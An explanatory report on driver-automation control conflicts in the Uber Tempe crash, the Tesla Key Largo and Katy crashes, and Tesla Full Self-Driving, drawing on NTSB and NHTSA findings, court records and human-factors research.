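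Uber said it added the wait because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, the same problem that led Ford to limit its cruise control. The concern was reasonable, since the software changed its classifications so often. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Those 25 cases show that following drivers sometimes failed to stop, though not that the test cars had braked without cause.

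Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software registered the emergency. The rough calculations below estimate its speed on reaching her if it had started braking immediately.

| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Speed on reaching Herzberg's position |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate, within both of Uber's limits | 35 mph |
| Immediate, up to 7 m/s² but building up four times faster | 23 mph |
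| Immediate, as hard as the car could brake | 5 mph |

Removing the wait alone would have made little difference, because the limit on how quickly braking could build up would have used most of the remaining time. Removing the limits as well would probably have saved her. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a police calculation that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet (64 cm) to clear the car. That takes about half a second at an ordinary walking pace, and the hardest braking would have delayed the car by about 0.8 seconds.

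Better perception could also have prevented the crash. Uber later ran the crash data through newer software, which classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. With that much warning, the car would not have needed emergency braking.

### Volvo's own emergency braking

The XC90 came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. Uber set both to switch off whenever its own software was driving. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two reasons. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and Volvo had not designed the brake module to prioritize between commands if its system and Uber's both tried to brake.

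The Tempe crash is closer to priority inversion in computing than most conflicts between drivers and cars are. Two controllers could send commands to the same brakes, and neither had priority over the other. Uber avoided the conflict by switching one off, which left only the controller that could not brake hard in an emergency.

In a simulation Volvo ran for the investigation, its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. Across 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked, the car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, even if the driver did nothing. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was meant to protect pedestrians. But a British group, Thatcham Research, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and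 a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's systems on. It had changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for when each system's braking took priority. It had also removed the one-second wait and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45, so this is weak evidence of how the changes would have worked at the original speed.

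### How the final report changed the early account

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published two months after the crash, stated that, according to Uber, emergency braking was "not enabled" under computer control, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. It added that the system was not designed to alert the driver. The final report instead described the one-second wait, the conditional braking and the alert that came too late. It also revised the time of first detection from about 6 seconds before impact to 5.6, and the recognition of an emergency from 1.3 seconds to 1.2.

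Some news coverage confused Volvo's emergency braking system with Uber's. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber had disabled Volvo's system to prevent erratic behaviour, but that was the reason for restricting Uber's own software. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* said Volvo's system had determined that the car needed to brake, although that system was off.

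The two reports also give different impressions of the lighting. The preliminary report noted that streetlights did not directly light the section where Herzberg crossed. Investigators later visited the site at the same time of night and found the lighting good enough for a driver to see her. A police officer driving the test car slowly towards the scene could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

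### Recognising the hazard and braking for it

An attentive safety driver was better placed than the software to recognise Herzberg, because almost anyone who saw a woman pushing a bicycle across the road would have understood where she was going. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from her, and the NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time. Counting from the software's first detection of her, before the car left the bend, the driver had 3.5 seconds to start braking fully. On these figures, relying on a person to notice pedestrians was reasonable if that person was watching.

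Relying on the driver was much less reasonable in the last 1.2 seconds, when the software had already detected the emergency and could have applied the brakes almost immediately. Instead, it delayed braking to give the driver time to respond, but the driver did not know about the delay. Given the response times that Horrey and Wickens measured, even an alert at the start of the delay would probably have come too late for a driver who had been looking away. The design therefore left the most urgent task with the slower party, and the delay could help only a driver who was already reacting.

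Uber also expected safety drivers to intervene in an emergency only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something. Like the drivers on the Swedish test track, they had to judge whether the car was going to act, though only Uber's drivers were supposed to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake.

### From two operators to one

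Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. Recording an event took one or two taps, but the driver had to look away from the road to do it. The change also removed the person most likely to notice that the driver was not watching the road.

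The safety driver told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but its log shows that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme on her phone for the whole trip. The cabin video shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds.

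Uber banned drivers from using their phones and had a camera in every car that could record violations, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company found 18 drivers breaking the rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash.

Uber's self-driving group also had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. According to Macrae, it could put new software on public roads before the software had passed a defined set of track tests, and staff with a safety concern could not halt testing.

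The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automation, because she was distracted by her phone, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

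The agency described the driver's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. This is plausible, because she had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Bainbridge's account of vigilance would predict a gradual loss of attention during the drive, but the programme started two minutes after she left the garage, before she reached a public road. If complacency was the cause, she had developed it on earlier trips.

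### The dispute over blame

Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (BusinessLIVE, *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). According to KTNV, the plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

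Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, had by then used the crash to illustrate a general argument about blame. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, people can misattribute the moral and legal blame to the person nearest to it, who had only limited control over what it did. That person becomes a "moral crumple zone", protecting the system as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. Elish's other examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

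Elish noted that within days of the Tempe crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Elish also questioned whether the safety driver's role was reasonable, given how badly people perform when they have to take over suddenly.

One objection is that Vasquez did have control, since she could have braked or steered at any moment and watching the road was her job. Elish wrote before the final report, when it was still unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at the test equipment or her phone. The streaming records and the tablet log make it much harder to see her as a careful operator failed by the system. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash despite the software's flaws.

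But Vasquez had no control over the one-second wait, the braking limits, the missing alert, or the decisions to switch off Volvo's system and have one person do the work of two. Her failure to watch does not justify those choices, which would have left Herzberg just as exposed if a conscientious driver had glanced away at the wrong moment. The NTSB put the driver's inattention first but also found that Uber had increased the risk by removing safeguards. When testing resumed, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

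## A pressed accelerator that cancels braking: the Key Largo and Katy crashes

Uber's engineers limited how their test car could brake in an emergency. In cars sold to the public, the driver can cancel some automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. Two fatal Tesla crashes, in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 and Katy, Texas, in 2026, happened after the drivers used the accelerator to override a Level 2 system.

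### Which input wins

The accelerator, brake and steering wheel each affect the automatic systems differently. The table shows the usual effects on Teslas from around the time of the Key Largo crash. Other makers' cars differ in the details.

| Driver's action | Adaptive cruise control | Lane centring | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the accelerator | Will not brake until the driver lets go, then returns to the set speed | Keeps steering | Stops if the driver accelerates hard |
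| Presses the brake | Switches off | Switches off | Stops if the driver presses and then releases the pedal |
| Turns the wheel firmly | Keeps running | Switches off | Stops if the turn is sharp |

The driver's input takes priority in almost every cell of the table, partly because a Level 2 driver is responsible for the car and needs the authority to control it. Drivers also sometimes know better than the system, as the tester Kang Lin did when a car braked for a damaged sign, and they may need to accelerate to get clear of a level crossing.

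Elon Musk explained in 2016 that Tesla's computer also can't predict whether a driver who is steering will turn to avoid an obstacle, so it brakes only at the last second. When the car is steering itself, the computer can estimate its path and brake earlier.

These rules treat a pressed pedal as a decision by the driver, but the pedal sensor measures only how far the pedal has moved. It does not detect whether the driver is looking at the road, has confused the pedals or has lost consciousness.

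### Key Largo

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road that ends at a T-junction with a stop sign. He had switched on Autopilot, which had a limit of 45 mph (72 km/h) on that kind of road, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph (100 km/h). The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts that both sides agreed on before the trial.

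He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously hurt.

McGee had overridden the 45 mph limit by pressing the accelerator, and about 66 seconds before impact a dashboard message warned him that the cruise control would not brake. Autopilot continued to steer until it switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 46 metres from the point of impact. No reason for the switch-off was recorded.

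The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no collision warning and its emergency braking never activated. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee had disabled the emergency braking by pressing the accelerator. He had not pressed it more than a fifth of the way down. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, thought the angle of the Tahoe, the lighting and the car's speed were among the likely reasons neither system activated. The emergency braking therefore might not have activated even if McGee had taken his foot off the accelerator.

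Cruise control would probably not have prevented the crash either. Autopilot did not stop for stop signs in 2019, and McGee knew from previous trips that he had to brake for this one himself. Without his foot on the accelerator, the car would have slowed towards 45 mph but would probably still have gone through the junction. At 45 mph, it would have had about half as much kinetic energy.

McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away if he had been looking. A car travelling at 62 mph covers that distance in 11 seconds. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard on a dry road could have stopped in about 90 metres.

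Pressing the accelerator nevertheless created a bad combination, because it cancelled the cruise control's braking but left the automatic steering on. McGee was responsible for slowing down while the car steered, and in the study by Carsten and colleagues, automatic steering left drivers freest to do other things. If pressing the accelerator had also switched off the steering, McGee would have had more reason to watch the road. But a sudden loss of steering would also be dangerous, as the Autopilot crashes after accidental disengagement show.

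### The Benavides trial

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot should not have worked on a road like this, that it did too little to monitor drivers, and that the car should have warned McGee or braked for the obstacles it detected. They also argued that Tesla's warnings about the system were inadequate.

The evidence on monitoring was particularly damaging. After repeated warnings, Autopilot locked the driver out for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. When he crashed, he had already had one strikeout that day and was one warning away from another.

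Moore argued that a week-long suspension would have prevented the crash, either because Autopilot would have been unavailable that day or because McGee would have driven more carefully to avoid losing it. Judge Beth Bloom allowed this opinion and noted that Tesla had since introduced such a suspension. But Moore conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without using Autopilot.

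In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. The car had detected his hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds, so in Tesla's view he was driving it himself. This supports Tesla's argument that he had control, but McGee satisfied the hand sensor while reaching for his phone.

Tesla also argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was "telling it to 'go'". Emergency braking systems of the time reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and extending them to objects beside or beyond the road would have caused more false braking. According to Tesla, the software that detected the Tahoe was running in a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and could not control the car. If so, the detection produced no braking command for McGee's press on the accelerator to override.

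The two sides also disagreed about what buyers expected. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that ordinary consumers would not expect a car to retake control from someone who was steering and accelerating. McGee testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle when it was on Autopilot, although he understood that it could not stop in every situation. His expectation resembles that of the Swedish test-track drivers, who waited for the car to act, but unlike them he was not watching the obstacle.

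In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

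The jury considered several theories together, so its verdict does not establish that an accelerator should never cancel braking. Tesla complained that nobody could tell which theories the jury had accepted.

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In August 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

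Much of the appeal concerns the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), another supporter of Tesla, argues that punitive damages are unavailable where a manufacturer followed industry standards, tried to reduce the risks and was not mainly at fault. Tesla had argued that, even if some such damages were allowed, Florida law capped them at three times the compensation it owed, or about $128 million, and that the US Constitution limited them to the amount of that compensation, about $43 million.

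### Katy

At about 8:03 pm on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 went straight through a T-junction in a residential part of Katy and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, who was 76. The road was dry and it was still light. The driver was using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system that, unlike the Autopilot in McGee's car, also handles junctions and residential streets.

The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports preliminary findings that the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator to 100% and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) when it crashed. The speed limit was 30 mph. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, put the speed at 73 mph and said the driver was still pressing the accelerator after the crash.

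The driver's reason for pressing the accelerator is unknown. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, he told police he had passed out, but his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The searches might suggest he wanted the car to go faster, but they do not show what he was doing that evening. Police said he was not drunk and was cooperating (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

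Fortune (2026) carried a report that the NTSB's finding suggested the software was not to blame. The Next Web's summary went further, saying the agency had found that the driver caused the crash. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and its preliminary report said all aspects of the crash remained under investigation. NHTSA opened a separate special crash investigation.

The NTSB's preliminary account also does not include when the driver pressed the pedal, or whether the car was still steering or tried to brake. By the time the car reached 70 mph, steering could not have saved it, and only slowing down earlier would have helped. Even with good grip, a car at that speed needs a curve with a radius of about 125 metres, far wider than an ordinary street corner.

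### Priority inversion or pedal error

In the Key Largo crash, McGee pressed the accelerator to go faster and kept his foot there after he had stopped watching the road. This differs from the usual pedal error, in which a driver presses the accelerator when intending to brake. The car was still receiving a routine instruction when the situation had become urgent. This counts as blocking only if the car would otherwise have braked, and the evidence for that is weak. The clearer fault in the division of work was that Autopilot kept steering for a driver who had repeatedly ignored its warnings.

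Whether the Katy crash involved priority inversion depends on why the driver pressed the accelerator. If he mistook it for the brake or had lost consciousness, the automation was better placed to slow the car, but the override rule gave him control. The crash would then be a case of priority inversion as well as pedal error, because the error began the emergency and the rule prevented the automation from correcting it. If he accelerated deliberately, the main explanation is reckless driving, though limiting the car's power on a short residential street might still have prevented the death.

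### Blocking a mistaken press

Carmakers already sell systems that can override the accelerator. Most work from a standstill or at low speed. If the driver presses the pedal hard with a wall or another vehicle close ahead, the car cuts its power and may also brake. Japan has decided to require such a system on new automatic passenger cars from September 2028. Toyota also offers a version there that is designed to detect abnormal pedal presses even when nothing is in front of the car, and to exclude deliberate acceleration, such as pulling away to make a turn.

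These designs suit car parks, where a driver who hits the wrong pedal may have only a metre or two to spare and a wrongly blocked press usually delays the driver by a few seconds. They would not have detected McGee's light press at 62 mph as a mistake. Systems that work only from a standstill would not have helped in Katy either if the car was already moving at street speed.

A system for faster roads would have more time to act. If a driver floored the accelerator at 30 mph and the car gained speed at 4 m/s², it would take about 4.5 seconds and 100 metres to reach 70 mph. If the car overrode the pedal after one second and braked hard, it would stop about 35 metres from where the driver first pressed it. These figures are illustrative because the NTSB has not published the car's speed or position when the driver in Katy pressed the pedal.

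A car that blocks hard acceleration may override a driver who is right. Someone overtaking on a two-lane road may need full power to get back into lane before an oncoming lorry arrives, and a car that cut the power because it misread the situation could cause a head-on crash. Drivers also accelerate hard to join motorways. A blocker is easier to justify where hard acceleration is rarely useful, such as on a 30 mph street that is about to end, but the car would then have to identify the road correctly.

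### Shared and alternating control

A car can also let the driver and the automation act at once, instead of letting one override the other. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology that compared these approaches for steering. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, 24 drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road while the car helped to steer and kept to 50 km/h.

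In shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel, so the driver could feel the automation's steering and push against it. In alternating control, which the researchers call traded control, the automation stopped steering completely when the driver applied more than a small force. It began to resume steering once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

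Each driver completed four trials with each type of control, in random order. In every trial, the car failed without warning by steering towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to prevent a collision.

| Measure | Alternating compared with shared control | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Time to react to the failure | 1.33 standard deviations longer | below 0.001 |
| Strongest force the driver applied | 0.57 higher | below 0.001 |
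| Smallest time to collision | 0.35 shorter | 0.03 |
| Number of interventions | 1.37 fewer | below 0.001 |

Drivers therefore reacted sooner and kept a larger safety margin with shared control. The difference in reaction time may partly reflect how the researchers measured it. They counted a reaction when the driver's force began to oppose the automation's with shared control, but when the driver took authority with alternating control. The safety margin does not have this problem, but its result is weaker and would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the eight comparisons the researchers made.

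Drivers who reacted more slowly tended to report having more control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Drivers also felt that the car understood them less when the two were steering against each other.

The researchers call their results preliminary. The participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from the university community. The researchers had told them that the automation might cause a collision. The participants also had no pedals, so the experiment did not test how drivers behave when they press the accelerator by mistake.

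The same idea can work for speed, however. Nissan has sold cars whose accelerator pushes back against the driver's foot when the car gets too close to the one ahead. A driver looking at the floor can feel that resistance but would miss a dashboard message. It would have helped McGee only if the end of the road or the parked Tahoe had triggered it, and it might not help a driver who has lost consciousness.

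### Whom the public blames

The jury in Key Largo put most of the fault on the driver, and surveys suggest the public tends to do the same. Beckers, Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, asked people to assign responsibility to the driver, the vehicle and its manufacturer. Participants blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

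This finding supports part of Elish's argument that blame falls on the person nearest to a failed system, and suggests that explaining how automation impairs drivers may not be enough to change whom people blame. But it does not show that the jury treated McGee unfairly, because he had about 11 seconds to see the junction and admitted that nothing had kept him from avoiding the crash.

According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot involved a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. The Benavides case was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. Benavides and Angulo had not chosen to use Autopilot or ignored any warnings, which may have made the jurors more willing to hold Tesla partly responsible.

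## The machine decides at junctions and the driver checks: Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

In Key Largo, George McGee knew that Autopilot would not stop at the junction and that he had to brake himself. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the Level 2 system in the Katy crash, does stop at junctions and decides when to set off again. The driver has to notice when it decides wrongly.

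### What the car decides and what the driver does

The driver enters a destination, and FSD follows a route to it. It chooses the lane and speed, responds to traffic lights and signs, and picks a gap in traffic when it turns. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Xinhua report, cites Tesla's description, which lists route navigation, steering, lane changes and parking. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reports 1.48 million paying users in mid-2026.

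As with any Level 2 system, the driver must supervise and step in when necessary. The driver is also legally responsible for any traffic offence the car commits.

Tesla monitors drivers mainly with a cabin camera that tracks whether they are looking at the road. Since 2024, drivers have not had to keep a hand on the wheel while the camera detects that they are watching, although the car still measures force on the wheel. The car warns drivers who look away for too long, and those who repeatedly ignore the warnings temporarily lose access to the system. But the camera cannot detect whether a driver looking at an oncoming lorry has realised that the car is about to turn in front of it.

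FSD is therefore the clearest example of a pattern where the machine makes the judgements and the person watches for things that people see easily, such as a red light or a turn-only lane. The driver also needs to know what the car is about to do, but its plan is inside the software. The screen shows some of it, such as the path ahead and the colour of the traffic light, but reading the screen takes the driver's eyes off the junction.

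### One red light, second by second

Suppose a car using FSD approaches a red light at 45 mph (20 metres a second). If it brakes comfortably, at 3 m/s², it needs 67 metres to stop. The driver can brake at 8 m/s² and stop in 25 metres, but first needs about 1.5 seconds to react, during which the car travels 30 metres.

| Distance to the stop line | Time to the line at 45 mph | What happens |
|---|---|---|
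| 100 m | 5.0 s | The light is red and the car is holding its speed, as it normally would |
| 67 m | 3.3 s | A car braking comfortably would start to slow |
| 55 m | 2.8 s | Last point at which the driver can decide to intervene and still stop at the line |
| 25 m | 1.3 s | Last point at which full braking can stop the car at the line |

A car that is going to stop and a car that is going to run the light behave identically until they are 67 metres from it. The first sign of an error is that the car has not slowed at the usual place, and the driver then has about 0.6 seconds to decide. If the car sometimes brakes later and harder, at 4 m/s², it does not need to start until it is 50 metres away, and a driver who waits to see whether it will brake there will intervene too late.

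These figures are somewhat pessimistic. A driver with a foot over the brake may react in a second, which roughly doubles the time left to decide, and stopping a metre or two past the line usually does no harm. The other road may also be empty, or its traffic may be able to stop.

The error is easier to spot when the car has already stopped at the light and then sets off, because it should not be moving at all. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² and the crossing traffic is 10 metres ahead, the driver must be braking hard within 2.8 seconds of the first movement. A driver who is watching the light can manage that, but one who relaxed when the car stopped has little over a second to notice that it is moving.

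Drifting into an oncoming lane is worse. A car in the middle of an ordinary lane has about 80 centimetres between its side and the line, so if it drifts sideways at a metre a second, it crosses the line in less than a second. Few drivers could prevent that, so their safety would depend on whether anything was coming.

### Why intervening early overrules correct decisions

A driver can prevent more errors by intervening before they are certain, but most of these interventions would override correct decisions, because nearly all of the car's decisions are correct, including most of those that look doubtful.

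In a hypothetical example, FSD makes a dangerous error at one junction in 10,000, and a cautious driver takes over at one in 100, whenever the braking seems late or the gap seems tight. Over 10,000 junctions, or about 500 days at 20 junctions a day, the driver takes over 100 times, and at least 99 of those interventions are unnecessary.

The interventions can still be worth making. If a crash does harm *C* and a needless intervention does harm *c*, the driver should intervene whenever the probability of a crash is above *c*/(*C* + *c*). If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless intervention, that threshold is about 0.1%, so the driver should take over even when the car is 99.9% likely to be right.

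Hardly any driver will keep intervening like this for 500 days. Each needless intervention annoys the driver immediately, but the driver almost never learns that an intervention was necessary, because taking over prevents them from seeing what the car would have done. Sudden braking also risks a rear-end collision.

In practice, some drivers intervene early. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023), researchers at Delft University of Technology interviewed 103 Tesla users about when they or the car switched the automation off. Drivers described taking over before the car could attempt a manoeuvre, because they trusted their own ability more than the car's. They also described taking over when the car ran red lights or stop signs, crept forward at junctions, chose the wrong lane or attempted a left turn across oncoming traffic.

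Drivers sometimes took over for reasons that had little to do with danger, such as a passenger's discomfort, embarrassment at the car's behaviour in front of other drivers, or being in a hurry. A count of disengagements is therefore a poor measure of how often the car would have crashed. The interviews also concern an older test version, FSD Beta, and the researchers recruited participants through online Tesla forums. Of those interviewed, 91% were men and 30% were engineers, so they probably watched the system more critically than most buyers do.

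### NHTSA's two investigations of how FSD drives

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic offences by cars using FSD, described in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). NHTSA accepts that the driver is responsible, and is examining whether unexpected actions by the car "forestall the driver's supervision". This is the timing problem at the red light, and it means the design could be at fault even though the driver has the duty to intervene.

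NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2024 into FSD collisions in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. It upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026 and described its findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

| | Traffic offences | Poor visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 2,882,566 | 3,203,754 |
| Reports | 58 at opening, 80 by December 2025 | 9 |
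| Crashes | 14 at opening | 9 |
| People injured | 23 at opening | 1 |
| Deaths | None at opening | 1 |
| Latest known stage | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |

In six of the crashes in the first investigation, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and collided with another vehicle. At least some of those cars had come to a complete stop first. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. An error that recurs at one place is easier for Tesla to fix and for local drivers to anticipate, but visiting drivers have no warning.

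Sina treats the cars that stopped and then set off as evidence that the cameras had detected the light and the software made a bad decision. That is plausible, though a car can also stop for a queue or misread the light after stopping. NHTSA has complaints of both kinds, including some that the car displayed the wrong colour.

Other drivers complained that the car had entered an oncoming lane, tried to turn the wrong way onto a road, or gone straight from a turn-only lane. Some of these incidents appeared to give the driver little warning or chance to intervene. The complaints are allegations, and NHTSA counts some of them under more than one heading.

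In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). For each crash, the agency asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first offence, including the car's planned path, what the car showed the driver, whether the system classed the driver as attentive, and what the driver did. It also asked Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. The request covered level crossings too. In June 2025, according to Sina, a car using FSD in Pennsylvania drove onto a railway line, and a freight train hit it a few minutes after its occupants got out.

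Tesla asked for more time, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) allowed a partial extension. By early September 2026 the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the agency's first formal stage, and had not led to a recall.

The visibility investigation has gone further and is now an engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla's software is supposed to detect when their view is too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect the problem or gave no alert until just before impact. In the one fatal crash, in November 2023, a car using FSD hit a pedestrian in Arizona. Tesla has since changed the software, but by its own analysis the change might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

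The division of work causes a different problem in fog or low sun. The driver can see these conditions but not how much of the road the cameras have lost. Only the car can detect that loss, so a late warning leaves the driver to guess how badly the cameras are impaired.

Neither set of counts gives a rate. Eighty reports among nearly three million cars may mean that offences are rare or that few people report them. NHTSA thinks Tesla may have under-reported crashes for part of the period because of its limited data and labelling. In August 2025 the agency also opened an audit of how promptly Tesla files its crash reports (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025).

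### The fatal crashes disclosed in autumn 2026

US carmakers must report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Tesla files these reports but withholds, as confidential business information, the crash description, the software version and whether the system was meant to work on that road. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their descriptions. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) explains how reporters at the electric-car news site Electrek worked around Tesla's omissions by comparing the town, time, car model and outcome in its filings with local news of fatal crashes.

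Between the end of August and mid-October 2026, Electrek published a series of matches between police accounts of crashes and Tesla's reports to NHTSA. In each case, police had described an ordinary crash, and Tesla had reported that driver assistance was engaged.

| Place and date of crash | What happened | Who died |
|---|---|---|
| Buena Vista, New Jersey, July 2025 | Tesla went through a stop sign and hit a turning car | Other driver |
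| Seminole County, Florida, October 2025 | Tesla was stationary in the centre lane of a motorway, and a lorry hit it | Tesla driver |
| Mesa, Arizona, October 2025 | Tesla was stationary on a motorway at about 3 am, and a pickup hit it | Tesla driver |
| Batavia, Illinois, March 2026 | Tesla turned left across the path of an oncoming pickup | Tesla passenger |
| Vineland, New Jersey, August 2026 | Tesla crossed a grass median into oncoming traffic | Other driver |

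In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches from an investigation of the same filings.

The Batavia crash fits the junction pattern best. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* that the car was turning left at 24 mph and that the pickup had the right of way. At that speed, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would need about 23 metres to stop. The driver would have had to decide to brake more than two seconds before reaching the pickup's path, quite possibly before the car had visibly begun to turn.

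However, the evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Tesla's filing does not identify which system was on. Lambert reasonably infers that it was FSD, because basic Autopilot cannot turn left at a junction, but adds that this does not show FSD was at fault. The driver may have pressed the accelerator to make the car go, which does not switch off the automated steering on a Tesla.

The missing information matters even more at Buena Vista. If the car was using FSD, stopping at the sign was the car's job, and the driver had to catch the error. If it was using basic Autopilot like McGee's, stopping was the driver's job. The filing fits either case, but the fault in the division of work would be quite different.

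In the crashes involving the two stationary cars, the partially automated car was the obstacle, the reverse of the San Antonio crash. Both cars were 2020 Model 3s, and Popa (2026) notes in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla recorded the system as engaged at 0 mph in both. The cars may have braked for something that was not there. They may also have stopped because the driver had stopped responding, since Tesla's software is designed to slow the car when a driver ignores its warnings. In that case, a stop intended as the safe response left an incapacitated driver in the path of lorries. Or the drivers may have switched the system off and stopped the cars themselves, since the 30-second rule also covers a system that has just been switched off. The public filings do not show which explanation is correct.

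Police in Vineland said a driver lost control, ran off the left side of the road and hit a tree before reaching the other carriageway. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, found that Tesla had reported driver assistance as engaged. A car can leave the road because the software steered it off, because the driver grabbed the wheel, or because the driver accidentally switched the steering off, as in the 111 Autopilot crashes that NHTSA identified in 2024. Any of these could happen within 30 seconds, in which a car at motorway speed travels nearly a kilometre.

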